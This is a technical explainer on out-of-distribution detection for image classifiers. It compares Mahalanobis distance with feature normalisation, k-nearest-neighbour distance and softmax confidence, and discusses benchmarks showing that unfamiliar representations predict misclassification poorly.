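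In their larger comparison, across 44 ImageNet classifiers, relative distance reduced the average FPR95 on near-OOD collections from 62.5% to 58.8% but increased it on far-OOD collections from 29.1% to 30.5%. This fits the method's purpose, which is to improve near-OOD detection.

### Representations of unequal length

Müller and Hein investigated why D² works much better on some networks than on others. One of their examples was SwinV2-B, an image classifier with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet. They tested it on NINCO, a collection of photographs from outside ImageNet's classes, which its makers had checked for stray ImageNet objects. With D², SwinV2-B had an FPR95 of 58.2%, compared with 31.3% for a vision transformer whose accuracy was lower, at 84.5%.

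They traced much of the difference to the lengths of the representations, also called feature norms. In a Gaussian class, the average squared length is

‖μ_c‖² + λ₁ + … + λ_d

and in a space with many dimensions most points should have a length close to this, because the random variations in the different directions largely average out. For a cloud centred on zero with a variance of 1 in each of 1,024 directions, nearly all the points have lengths between 30 and 34.

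SwinV2-B has 1,024 features, but the lengths of its feature vectors varied much more than they would if the classes were Gaussian with the same means and covariance. The lengths varied both between and within classes, with heavy tails (far more extreme values than Gaussian classes would produce). The variances of individual classes also differed considerably from the shared variance.

For example, suppose one class has long, widely spread representations with a variance of 9, and another has short ones with a variance of 1. If the classes are equally large, the shared variance is 5. A point 3 units from the mean of the compact class is three standard deviations out, which is rare, but its D² is only 9/5 = 1.8. A point 6 units from the mean of the spread-out class is only two standard deviations out, but its D² is 36/5 = 7.2. The detector therefore flags the second point rather than the first,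 even though the second is more typical of its class.

In SwinV2-B, images with short representations tended to get a low D² whether or not they were OOD. Müller and Hein confirmed the effect by rescaling only the OOD representations. The detector flagged every OOD image when they doubled the lengths, and none when they halved them or even shrank them to zero.

In many of these networks, the natural OOD photographs in NINCO had longer representations than ImageNet photographs, while random noise and other artificial images tended to have shorter ones. Length alone is therefore an unreliable warning of unfamiliar inputs, although such inputs are sometimes thought to produce weaker activations.

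Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every representation by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances:

h(x) / ‖h(x)‖

For example, (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8), so only the direction of the representation is left. In SwinV2-B, this normalization made the features more nearly Gaussian and the class variances more alike. It also spread the false alarms more evenly across classes. The ordinary images that the detector rejected came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before the change and 728 afterwards. If the rejections were random, they would come from roughly 900.

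On NINCO, normalising reduced the FPR95 of SwinV2-B from 58.2% to 31.3%. Over all 44 networks and five OOD collections, it reduced the average from 42.5% to 34.9%. The average was 47.8% for fDBD, the detector based on decision boundaries, and 52.7% for the MSP. Normalising improved relative distance less, from 41.8% to 38.9%.

A single ResNet-50 trained by contrastive learning accounts for more than a point of the average improvement. Its FPR95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. Contrastive learning typically compares images by the direction of their representations and leaves the lengths unconstrained.

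Three networks got worse, by two to three points each:

- Two were vision transformers trained with "augreg", a carefully tuned mix of image alterations and regularisation. Their lengths already varied little and their features were close to Gaussian, so there was no problem for normalisation to fix.
- The third was an ordinary ResNet-50. Its FPR95 improved on near-OOD collections, from 75.5% to 65.4%, but rose on far-OOD collections from 32.2% to 43.0%.

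Normalisation also helped with tests that should be easy. The benchmark *In or Out?* includes 17 sets of artificial images, such as noise and plain colours, and a detector fails a set if its FPR95 is 10% or more. These images often produce weak activations and therefore short representations, which plain D² can mistake for ordinary representations. SwinV2-B failed 10 of the 17 sets before normalisation and none afterwards.

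Normalisation did not help every network. Of the 39 networks in Müller and Hein's results, 35 failed at least one set with plain D². After normalisation, 20 did, including two that had previously passed every set and now failed one. ConvNeXt-B improved only from 16 failures to 15. Of the 20 networks that failed after normalisation, 16 had trained only on ImageNet, with no pretraining on a larger dataset, so pretraining seems to matter too.

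### Dependence on pretraining

Many image classifiers learn from a large collection of images (pretraining) before training on the task itself (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning can change D² as much as a different design would. Müller and Hein tested two vision transformers with the same design and pretraining, but different learning rates and image alterations during fine-tuning. Plain D² had an FPR95 of 25.7% on one and 54.2% on the other, although the second classified images slightly more accurately.

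*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) compared more combinations of pretraining and fine-tuning. The table shows the average FPR95 over five OOD collections for two network families. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes.

| Network | Training | Plain D² | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | ImageNet only | 45.7% | 45.0% |
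| ViT | ImageNet-21k only | 53.2% | 39.8% |
| ViT | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 35.7% | 37.6% |
| EVA02 | Unlabelled images only | 53.4% | 44.0% |
| EVA02 | Unlabelled images, then ImageNet-21k | 56.5% | 36.7% |
| EVA02 | Unlabelled images, then ImageNet | 37.6% | 40.3% |

Plain D² did poorly on the networks that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet, while relative distance did much better. DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled images, was an exception, with an FPR95 of 33.8% for plain D² and 41.4% for relative distance. Networks that were over 10 points more accurate than others did not necessarily detect OOD images better.

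Results from different studies are hard to compare even for the same network. Müller and Hein got an FPR95 of 25.7% for a ViT trained on ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet, while Janiak and colleagues got 35.7% for the same network on the same five OOD datasets. The papers also list different accuracies for the network (84.5% and 78.5%), so the two teams probably prepared the images or features differently.

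Janiak and colleagues also found that the most useful directions differ between networks. Some networks needed only a few high-variance directions to nearly reach their best FPR95, while others needed most of their roughly 768 directions. The ViT trained only on ImageNet-21k did best with its low-variance directions, as did Kamoi and Kobayashi's network.

To predict which networks would suit D², Janiak and colleagues looked for properties that they could measure without OOD data. They settled on the product of two numbers. One is the local intrinsic dimension m, which describes how many directions the data spread into around a typical point. If r₁, …, r_k are the distances from a point to its k nearest neighbours, the estimate is

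m = −k / (log(r₁/r_k) + … + log(r_k/r_k))

The estimate uses each point's 50 nearest neighbours (k = 50) and is averaged over the data. It works because the number of neighbours within a distance r grows roughly as r^m, where m is the dimension. In one dimension, about half of the 50 neighbours are within half the distance to the farthest one. In ten dimensions, only about one in a thousand would be, so the neighbours' distances are nearly equal.

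The other number is the slope of the within-class variances. With the variances sorted from largest to smallest, Janiak and colleagues fitted a straight line to their logarithms:

log λ_i ≈ a + s · i

A steep slope means that a few directions contain most of the variation within classes. The product m|s| tended to be lower in networks where D² worked better. Janiak and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between how compact the classes are and how many directions the data spread into locally. With few directions, OOD inputs have few ways to stand out, so the classes need to be more compact than they would with many.

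They then used the same product to decide how much to normalise. Their method, radial scaling, replaces each representation z with

z / ‖z‖^β

The new length is ‖z‖^(1−β). Setting β to 0 leaves the representation unchanged, and setting it to 1 gives the unit length of Mahalanobis++. Values in between reduce the differences in length without removing them. With β = 0.5, for instance, lengths of 10 and 40 become about 3.2 and 6.3, so their ratio falls from 4 to 2. A negative β increases the differences.

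The best β varied widely across networks and OOD datasets. To choose one without OOD data, Janiak and colleagues computed m|s| for values of β between −2 and 2 and picked the β at the clearest peak or trough. They usually picked a peak, even though a lower m|s| was associated with better detection across networks. They acknowledge that a pattern across networks need not hold within one, but the mismatch makes m|s| harder to interpret as a general measure of quality.

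The chosen β gave a small improvement over unit length. On 12 networks, the average FPR95 was 37.2% for plain D², 36.0% with unit length and 35.3% with the chosen β. On a wider set of 21 networks, the averages were 40.4%, 37.6% and 37.2%, respectively.

Radial scaling was most useful where normalizing features to unit length made detection worse. On the ViT trained on ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet, normalizing to unit length raised the FPR95 from 35.7% to 38.7%, while radial scaling with the chosen β gave 35.8%. On a large EVA02 network, however, the rule for choosing β gave a poor value. The FPR95 was 37.0% with plain D², 37.8% with unit length and 40.2% with the chosen β.

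## How does nearest-neighbour distance detect unfamiliar inputs?

Nearest-neighbour detection flags an input if its representation is far from the nearest training representations. Unlike Mahalanobis distance, it doesn't assume that each class forms a Gaussian cloud, so it can adapt to training data of any shape. It often beats a Gaussian fitted to raw features, but a Gaussian fitted to unit-length features has usually beaten it in recent tests.

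### The algorithm

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, compute the score as follows:

1. Run every training image through the network and store its penultimate-layer representation.
2. Divide each stored representation by its length, so that all of them have length 1.
3. Do the same for a new input, then measure its ordinary distance to every stored representation.
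4. Sort these distances. The k-th smallest, r_k, is the input's score.
5. Flag the input if r_k is above a threshold that lets 95% of ID inputs pass.

If the five smallest distances are 0.2, 0.3, 0.35, 0.5 and 0.9, then k = 3 gives a score of 0.35, the third smallest. With k = 1, a single odd training image could make a nearby OOD input look familiar. With a larger k, an input needs more training images close to it to look familiar.

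Setting the threshold requires no OOD data. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes setting it at the 95th percentile of the stored representations' own k-th-neighbour distances. Held-out images are a safer choice for this calculation, because the network has already fitted its training images, and new ordinary images may lie slightly farther from the stored representations.

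Scaling the representations to unit length is essential. Suppose a stored representation is at (10, 0), an ordinary new image is at (20, 0) and an OOD image is at (2, 3.5). The ordinary image points in the same direction as the stored one but is 10 away from it, while the OOD image is only 8.7 away. After scaling, the ordinary image is 0 away and the OOD image is about 1 away. Sun and colleagues found that scaling cut the FPR95 from about 99% to 38% on an ImageNet network.

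### The 2022 experiments

Sun and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They also trained versions of both with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls together the representations of images in the same class. The table shows the average FPR95 across five OOD collections for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. The Gaussian detector is Mahalanobis distance for the ordinary networks and a related method, SSD+, for the contrastive ones.

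| Training data | Training method | MSP | Gaussian detector | k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 57.7% | 37.9% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | contrastive | not tested | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| ImageNet | ordinary | 67.0% | 87.4% | 54.7% |
| ImageNet | contrastive | not tested | 63.2% | 38.5% |

k-NN had the best average in every row, but not on every collection. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five. For house numbers, its FPR95 was 9%, compared with 28% for k-NN. It lost on average because it did very badly on the other two collections.

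On the ordinary ImageNet network, k-NN's lead over the MSP came entirely from close-up photographs of textures, where k-NN had an FPR95 of 11% and the MSP had 68%. On the other three collections, which show wildlife and scenes, k-NN averaged 69% and the MSP 67%. Contrastive training improved k-NN on all three.

The best k depended on how much data was stored. Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5,000, and k = 1,000 worked best with the full ImageNet training set. When they stored a random 1% of the images, k = 10 worked best, and the contrastive network's FPR95 rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%.

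Averaging the k smallest distances worked about as well as using only the k-th. *Catalyst* (2026) defines k-NN as this average, but its formula uses raw representations. Results labelled "k-NN" may therefore come from different methods.

### From distance to density

A k-NN distance is also an estimate of how densely the training data fill the space around an input. If k of the n training points lie within a distance r_k, that ball contains a share k/n of the data. Dividing the share by the ball's volume gives the estimated density:

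p(x) = k / (n · V_d · r_k^d)

V_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. As *Certified Interpolation Oversampling* (2025) notes, Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry published this estimator in 1965. For data on a curved surface, d should be the surface's intrinsic dimension. When d is 10, doubling the distance divides the estimated density by 2^10, or 1,024.

Storing 1% of the images worked with 1% of the original k because the ratio k/n in the formula stays the same, so r_k hardly changes.

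The detector does not require a value for d. If the dimension is the same everywhere, a larger r_k always means a lower density, so ranking inputs by either gives the same order. The dimension matters only for estimating the density itself. Sun and colleagues use the number of features minus one, because unit-length representations lie on the surface of a sphere. With 512 features, a 1% increase in distance would divide the density by about 160. At an intrinsic dimension of 10, it would divide it by only 1.1.

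Intrinsic dimension is hard to measure. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, prove that in nearly all common networks the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next. Yet estimates from the usual methods, which compare distances to near neighbours, do rise in the early layers. These methods also greatly underestimate the true dimension when it is high. A density calculated from such an estimate could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

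Sun and colleagues use the density formula to justify their detector. Suppose a share ε of all inputs is OOD. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input with representation z is ID is

P(ID | z) = (1 − ε)p_in(z) / [(1 − ε)p_in(z) + εp_out(z)]

where p_in and p_out are the densities of ID and OOD inputs. They substitute the k-NN estimate for p_in. For p_out, they assume that OOD inputs are spread evenly over the places where the ID density is below a cutoff, and never occur anywhere else. They then prove that a suitable threshold on r_k accepts exactly the same inputs as a threshold on the estimated probability.

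The result depends largely on the assumption about p_out, which excludes the OOD inputs that k-NN is bound to miss because they land inside a training cluster.

The theorem also concerns estimated probabilities, which may be far from the true ones. The estimate converges as n and k grow and k/n shrinks, but the error bound contains the term (k/n)^(1/(m − 1)), where m is the number of features. With k = 50, n = 50,000 and m = 512, this term is 0.99, so it has barely shrunk from 1. If the data were really 10-dimensional and the bound used that dimension instead of m − 1, the term would be 0.50.

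### A circle that separates three measures

A simple example shows how k-NN distance differs from both Mahalanobis distance and hull membership. Suppose 1,000 training points lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, all in one class, and nobody scales the representations. The mean is the centre of the circle. Each coordinate has a variance of 1/2 and the two are uncorrelated, so

D² = (a² + b²) / 0.5

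for a point (a, b).

| Point | Convex hull | D² | Distance to nearest training point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, (0, 0) | inside | 0 | 1 |
| (1.1, 0) | outside | 2.42 | about 0.1 |
| Any training point | on its edge | 2 | 0 |

The centre is more ordinary than (1.1, 0) by hull membership and D². Its D² is even lower than that of the training points, although none of them is near it. But its nearest-neighbour distance is ten times that of (1.1, 0).

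A Gaussian has its highest density at the mean, so it describes a ring badly. It also describes a class badly if the class consists of two separate clusters, such as red and green apples, and the mean falls in the gap between them.

Scaling to unit length would move the point (1.1, 0) to (1, 0), which is on the circle. The centre has no direction, so it could not be scaled.

### Nearly equal distances in high dimensions

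In many high-dimensional distributions, all the points are nearly the same distance apart. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with 10,000 distances between random points in a Gaussian cloud. In 300 dimensions, most of the distances were about 25 and none was below 20. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) found the same trend for uniform, heavy-tailed and sparse data.

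*How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ghosal, Sun and Li, 2023) gives an example with 50,000 points spread evenly through a 2,048-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A smaller cube that holds ten of these points must have sides of about 0.9958, so the "neighbourhood" spans almost the full width of the space in every dimension.

A detector can still work when an input's nearest neighbours are barely closer than the rest of the training data, because it compares r_k between inputs. Suppose the training data form a Gaussian cloud in 512 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, while OOD inputs have a standard deviation of 1.1. An ID input is typically about 32 from a training point, and an OOD input about 33.6. The gap is only 1.6, or 5%, but this typical distance varies by only about 0.5 from one ID input to the next, so most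 OOD inputs stand out.

Irrelevant directions are a more serious problem. If an OOD input is unusual in five of 512 features, random variation in the other 507 can hide the difference.

High dimensionality usually affects representations of real images less than random points. Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*, explain that distances become nearly equal only if their variance approaches zero relative to their squared mean. Clusters prevent this because distances within a cluster remain much smaller than distances between clusters. The paper also cites estimated intrinsic dimensions of 12 to 19 for image representations with 128 to 512 features, though such estimates may be too low.

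Ghosal and colleagues reduce the number of features during training by keeping, for each class, only those that contribute most to the logit. They then apply ordinary k-NN to the resulting representations. On CIFAR-100, this reduced the average FPR95 from 47.2% to 31.3% without lowering accuracy. An intermediate number of features worked best. However, the method requires changing how the network is trained, while ordinary k-NN works on any trained classifier.

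### Dense and sparse classes

A single threshold on r_k treats compact and spread-out classes alike, much as a shared covariance matrix does. The threshold can therefore accept an OOD input well outside a compact class and reject ordinary members of a spread-out one.

Small classes have a related problem. If a class has only 50 stored images and k is 200, the k-th neighbour must belong to a different class, so every image of the small class looks unfamiliar.

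The local outlier factor, an older method, handles uneven density by comparing the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. When Sun and colleagues tried it on their contrastive CIFAR-10 network, it did much worse than plain k-NN, with an FPR95 of 40% compared with 11% for k-NN. Contrastive training may handle uneven density better, since it makes the classes more compact.

Outliers among the stored training images can also make OOD inputs seem familiar. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* that some training representations lie far from the rest and close to OOD inputs. They limit how far each feature can deviate from its training mean and move any stored value beyond that limit back to it. This lowered k-NN's FPR95 on wildlife photographs by 5.7 points and kept its strong performance on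 textures.

### Storage and search

k-NN has to keep the training representations for as long as it is in use. At four bytes per number, 50,000 representations with 512 features take about 100 megabytes. ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, with 2,048 features each, take about 10.5 gigabytes. A Gaussian fit to the same data needs only the class means and one covariance matrix, or about 25 megabytes. Storing 1% of the images brings k-NN down to about 105 megabytes.

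Published speed comparisons for k-NN conflict. Sun and colleagues measured 10.3 milliseconds per image for k-NN with the full ImageNet set, 7.0 with 1% of it, and 35.8 for Mahalanobis distance. Liu and colleagues found that k-NN took 258 seconds to process five OOD collections, while a Gaussian detector took 75. The software evidently affects speed at least as much as the method does.

Sun and colleagues compared each input with every stored representation. Approximate search is faster because it checks only promising candidates, but it can miss true neighbours. This makes r_k too large and can cause false alarms. Lakshman and colleagues tested two popular search methods on a million artificial vectors. When the data had no structure, both methods missed more neighbours as the dimension rose, but they remained accurate when the data formed five clusters.

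### When k-NN beats a Gaussian fit

k-NN has the clearest advantage when raw features fit the Gaussian model badly. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test on their representations and found that no class was normally distributed. With many images per class, however, such a test can reject even a small departure from normality, so detection results are better evidence.

On CIFAR-100, k-NN usually performs better than plain Mahalanobis distance. *RankOOD* (2025) reports an FPR95 of 61% for k-NN and 84% for Mahalanobis distance on near-OOD collections, and 54% and 72% on far-OOD ones. The MSP did better than both on near-OOD collections, with 55%. Müller and Hein found that k-NN outperformed plain Mahalanobis distance on six of eight CIFAR-100 classifiers. On their 44 ImageNet classifiers, k-NN averaged 48.9% and outperformed plain Mahalanobis distance on only nine.

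Those comparisons give k-NN an advantage, because it uses unit-length features and plain Mahalanobis distance does not. When Müller and Hein scaled the features to unit length for both methods, Mahalanobis distance did better on all 44 ImageNet classifiers and on seven of the eight CIFAR-100 classifiers, with a near tie on the eighth. One possible reason is that the ordinary distance used in k-NN gives no extra weight to the low-variance directions that proved so useful in Kamoi and Kobayashi's tests.

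For contrastive networks, Sun and colleagues reported in 2022 that k-NN led SSD+ by 25 points on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues used OOD images from the same four sources and got almost the same result for k-NN, 39.5%, but their Gaussian detector was close behind at 42.3%. On a contrastive ResNet-50 with different OOD images, Müller and Hein got 47.0% for k-NN and 44.5% for a Gaussian fitted to unit-length features. The large lead in the 2022 study therefore seems to have depended on the details of the Gaussian method.

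k-NN remains a sensible choice when a class has several clusters or an irregular shape, as in the circle example. It can also add to other scores. NNGuide, a method from 2023, multiplies a confidence score based on the logits by the input's similarity to its nearest neighbours. In Liu and colleagues' ImageNet tests, this reduced the average FPR95 from 38.9% to 27.9%, although it did worse than k-NN on textures (24.7% against 15.6%). Limiting extreme stored values as well brought the average down to 25.3%.

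Gaussian methods have also kept improving. In *MahaVar*, Kim and Yoon (2026) use an input's distances to all the classes instead of only the nearest. An in-distribution input tends to be close to one class and far from the others, so its distances vary more than those of an out-of-distribution input. Adding this variance to the score gave the best results of all the methods they tested on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

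The hardest recent test uses images from ImageNet itself. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 ImageNet validation images that have an ImageNet label but show something outside its thousand classes, such as a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labelled "electric ray". Because these images come from the same source as the ordinary ones, a detector can't rely on differences in style. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors, including k-NN, on eight classifiers. A version of Mahalanobis distance with unit-length features was best on six of the classifiers, but even the best combination of classifier and detector had an FPR95 of 64.4%.

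## Does an unfamiliar representation mean a wrong answer?

Networks make mistakes more often on inputs with unfamiliar representations, but they classify many of these inputs correctly and make many of their mistakes on inputs whose representations look ordinary. In image classifiers, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) usually detects errors better than distance from the training data does. Distance is most useful for inputs from classes the network never learned, but even there it fails if training has discarded the features that would distinguish those classes.

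### Four cases

A classifier trained only on cats and dogs can give a right or wrong answer, and its representation of the input can be familiar or unfamiliar.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar representation | An ordinary photograph of a cat, labelled "cat" | A fluffy dog labelled "cat", whose representation is in the middle of the training cats |
| Unfamiliar representation | A charcoal drawing of a cat, labelled "cat" | An aeroplane, labelled "dog" |

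A monitor that flags distant representations handles the cat photograph and the aeroplane correctly, but it misses the fluffy dog and raises a false alarm about the drawing. How well it works therefore depends on how common each case is.

A new class can also fall in the familiar row, as a fox would if the network represented it much like a dog.

### Radar images that are unfamiliar but correctly classified

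In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey and colleagues counted how often a k-NN detector's warnings coincided with errors. They trained 50 copies of a small residual network to recognise ten kinds of target in simulated radar images. Adding heavy random noise to the training images raised the networks' accuracy on a validation set of real radar images from 11–26% to 73–92%.

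The detector measured the distance from each image's representation to the nearest training representation, and its threshold was meant to flag 1% of images like the training data. The table pools the results for the four networks studied in detail.

| Test images | Share flagged | Accuracy on unflagged images | Accuracy on flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise | 1.5% | 95% | 77% |
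| Simulated, without noise | 74% | 98% | 95% |
| Real, from a similar angle | 27% | 84% | 67% |
| Real, from a steeper angle | 88% | 62% | 54% |

The detector flagged most of the simulated images without noise as unfamiliar, because the networks had trained only on noisy versions. The networks still classified 95% of the flagged images correctly. The share of flagged images was also a misleading guide to which collection would cause more errors, since the detector flagged far fewer of the real images from a similar angle, although the networks made many more mistakes on them.

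Within each collection, flagged images did have a higher error rate. Among the noisy simulated images, it was 23% for flagged images and 5% for the rest. But the detector flagged so few of these images that it caught only 7% of the errors.

Rainey and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is not a good proxy for a model's performance. That is true for comparisons between collections, but distance did give some information about performance on individual images from the same source. Comparing networks gave weaker results. Across all 50 networks, the share of images classed as familiar was significantly correlated with accuracy only for real images from a similar angle, and the correlation was modest, at 0.30 to 0.36.

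The detector also flagged every image in two collections that had nothing to do with the task, one of photographs of household objects and one of pure noise.

### How a perfect OOD detector can miss most errors

A hypothetical detector flags every input from outside the training distribution and nothing else. It monitors a classifier trained only on daylight photographs, so it flags photographs taken at night as well as photographs of new classes. The classifier is wrong on 5% of ordinary photographs, 10% of night photographs and all photographs of new classes.

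| 1,000 inputs | Wrong answers | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 ordinary, 100 from new classes | 145 | 100 | 0 |
| 1,000 ordinary | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 900 ordinary, 100 taken at night | 55 | 10 | 90 |

The detector identifies unfamiliar inputs perfectly in all three rows, but it detects failures well only in the first. An OOD benchmark usually resembles the first row, except that it doesn't count the 45 missed errors on ordinary photographs.

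A training method that improves out-of-distribution detection can make misclassification detection worse. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* compares two ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, one in the standard way and one with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix network was better at detecting handwritten digits as out-of-distribution, but its maximum softmax probability was worse at filtering out errors on ordinary test images.

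### A benchmark for failures of every kind

Jaeger and colleagues blame three pitfalls for this confusion between the two tasks:

- Four research fields study failure detection with different tests, so many competing methods never meet. Some of the tests are also unfair. If a method changes the classifier, it changes which answers are wrong, and it can gain by adding errors that are easy to detect.
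- The tests cover few causes of failure. Most use either ordinary test images or new classes, and leave out the many shifts that change an image's appearance but not its label.
- OOD tests ask whether an input is an outlier, not whether the classifier's answer is wrong.

The FD-Shifts benchmark covers wildlife photographs, tissue slides, house numbers and everyday objects. It includes ordinary test images, new classes, 15 kinds of image corruption and "sub-class shifts", such as breeds of ape missing from the training data.

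The benchmark's measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). It is the average of the error rates among the most trusted prediction, the two most trusted, and so on up to the whole list. If five predictions, in order of trust, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, so the AURC is about 0.20. Moving both errors to the end would lower it to 0.13, the best possible value for a classifier with two errors in five.

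A low AURC requires few errors and a score that ranks them last, so AURC and AUROC can favor different methods. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate confidence, ranked errors better than an MSP averaged over 50 runs with randomly chosen activations switched off. But the averaging also made the classifier more accurate, and the averaged MSP had the lower AURC, 0.067 compared with ConfidNet's 0.073.

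The next table shows AURC, multiplied by 1,000, for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. Lower values are better.

| Test images | MSP | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14 | 21 |
| Unseen kinds of known classes | 70 | 158 |
| Corrupted | 69 | 83 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| House numbers | 456 | 470 |

Mahalanobis distance did better only on two of the three collections of new classes. It did worst, relative to the MSP, on unseen kinds of known classes, where an input can look unfamiliar and still have a correct label available. (The values for new classes are high for both scores because every OOD input counts as a failure.)

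Across the benchmark, either the plain MSP or its averaged version was best or close to best on all ordinary test sets and on every shift except new classes. Scores designed for OOD detection were best mainly on far-OOD datasets. None of the more elaborate methods beat the MSP across the whole range of failures.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding in standard 32-bit arithmetic can make the MSP look worse than it is. The largest 32-bit number below one is about 0.00000006 less than one. If the top logit leads the others by more than about 17, the MSP rounds to exactly one, and those images can no longer be ranked against each other. This happened to 82% of CIFAR-10 images with a vision transformer. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised the MSP's AUROC for detecting errors from 0.86 to 0.95. In some published comparisons, other methods may therefore have beaten an MSP baseline that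 was weakened by rounding.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The MSP still does better in more recent tests, even against newer geometric scores. Shin and Kim compared 20 scores on ImageNet classifiers under 77 shifts, including 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, drawings of familiar objects, and photographs that are unusually hard to classify. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting errors made by three of these classifiers.

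| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| TrustScore | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| fDBD | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| k-NN distance | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

On ViT-B/16, Mahalanobis distance predicted errors worse than chance, because representations of misclassified inputs tended to lie closer to a class mean than those of correctly classified ones. Scaling the representations to unit length, which helps a lot in OOD detection, raised the AUROC only from 0.42 to 0.46.

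TrustScore compares the distance to the predicted class with the distance to the nearest other class, and fDBD uses distances to the decision boundaries. Both depend on how close an input is to another class, and both were much more consistent than distance from the training data. The MSP is a strong default, but fDBD slightly beat it on two CIFAR-100 classifiers, with an average AUROC of 0.80 compared with 0.79. Kalita and Singh cite a medical imaging benchmark in which no score was best in every setting. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites recent studies in which methods tuned for OOD detection generally did worse at detecting failures.

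In a small experiment in *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured how far each test image was from the average representation of its predicted class. Misclassified images were farther away on average (0.71, compared with 0.56 for correctly classified ones), so distance contained information about errors. But it was a weaker score than the MSP, with an AUROC of 0.82 compared with 0.92.

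The difference was clearest among the most trusted predictions. The network had misclassified 48 of the 5,000 images with the smallest distances, but only 8 of the 5,000 with the highest MSP. Those 48 errors are real examples of the case illustrated by the fluffy dog in the first table, where the representation looks ordinary but the label is wrong.

Gogulapati then chose thresholds that guaranteed, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most 5% among accepted images from the same source. With 1,000 labelled images for setting the threshold, the MSP threshold accepted 85% of the test images and the distance threshold accepted 62%. With 250 labelled images, the MSP threshold accepted 71%, but no distance threshold met the requirement. The study used one training run. Its distance measure ignores correlations between features, so a better measure might have narrowed the gap.

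### Features that training discards

New classes should be the easiest failures for a distance score to catch, since every answer is wrong and the input really is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues, who gave the example of the aeroplane shown to a cat-and-dog classifier, argue that distance can fail even here because it measures whether the network's features are unusual, not whether the input comes from a new distribution.

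A ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks) reached 95% accuracy. Its representations of dogs, which were not in its training data, overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

As with the pacemakers in the chest X-rays, this probably happens because training rewards only features that help with the task. A network can tell a cat from an aeroplane or a truck just by recognising a furry animal. The shape of the snout would distinguish cats from dogs, but representing it wouldn't reduce the training loss much, so training does little to make the network learn it.

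Confidence scores have the same problem. Li and colleagues trained another small network to distinguish cars from trucks, and it labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Shin and Kim acknowledge that their combined score also cannot catch a confident error if the representation is entirely typical of the wrong class.

To find out how much information survives in larger networks, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate ImageNet representations from OOD ones. They trained it on labelled examples from the same OOD collection it would be tested on, which real detectors never have. Even so, on hard collections it couldn't separate the two groups cleanly in any of four ImageNet networks.

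They call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses these features. This claim is slightly too strong, because a linear classifier can separate groups only with a flat boundary. If OOD points surrounded the ID points on all sides, it would fail, but distance from the centre would work. The experiment is still good evidence that much of the needed information is missing or hard to extract.

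### Useful directions that nobody knows in advance

Even if a representation contains the information a detector needs, the detector has to use the right directions. Li and colleagues pooled the ID and OOD representations, found their main directions of variation and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the linear classifier.

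But the directions that worked best for one OOD collection worked poorly for others. With the small vision transformer ViT-S/16, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD, a collection of new classes, improved detection of those classes but considerably worsened detection of textures and wildlife. The 10-point gain is therefore an upper limit that a detector could reach only if someone knew in advance which unfamiliar inputs would appear.

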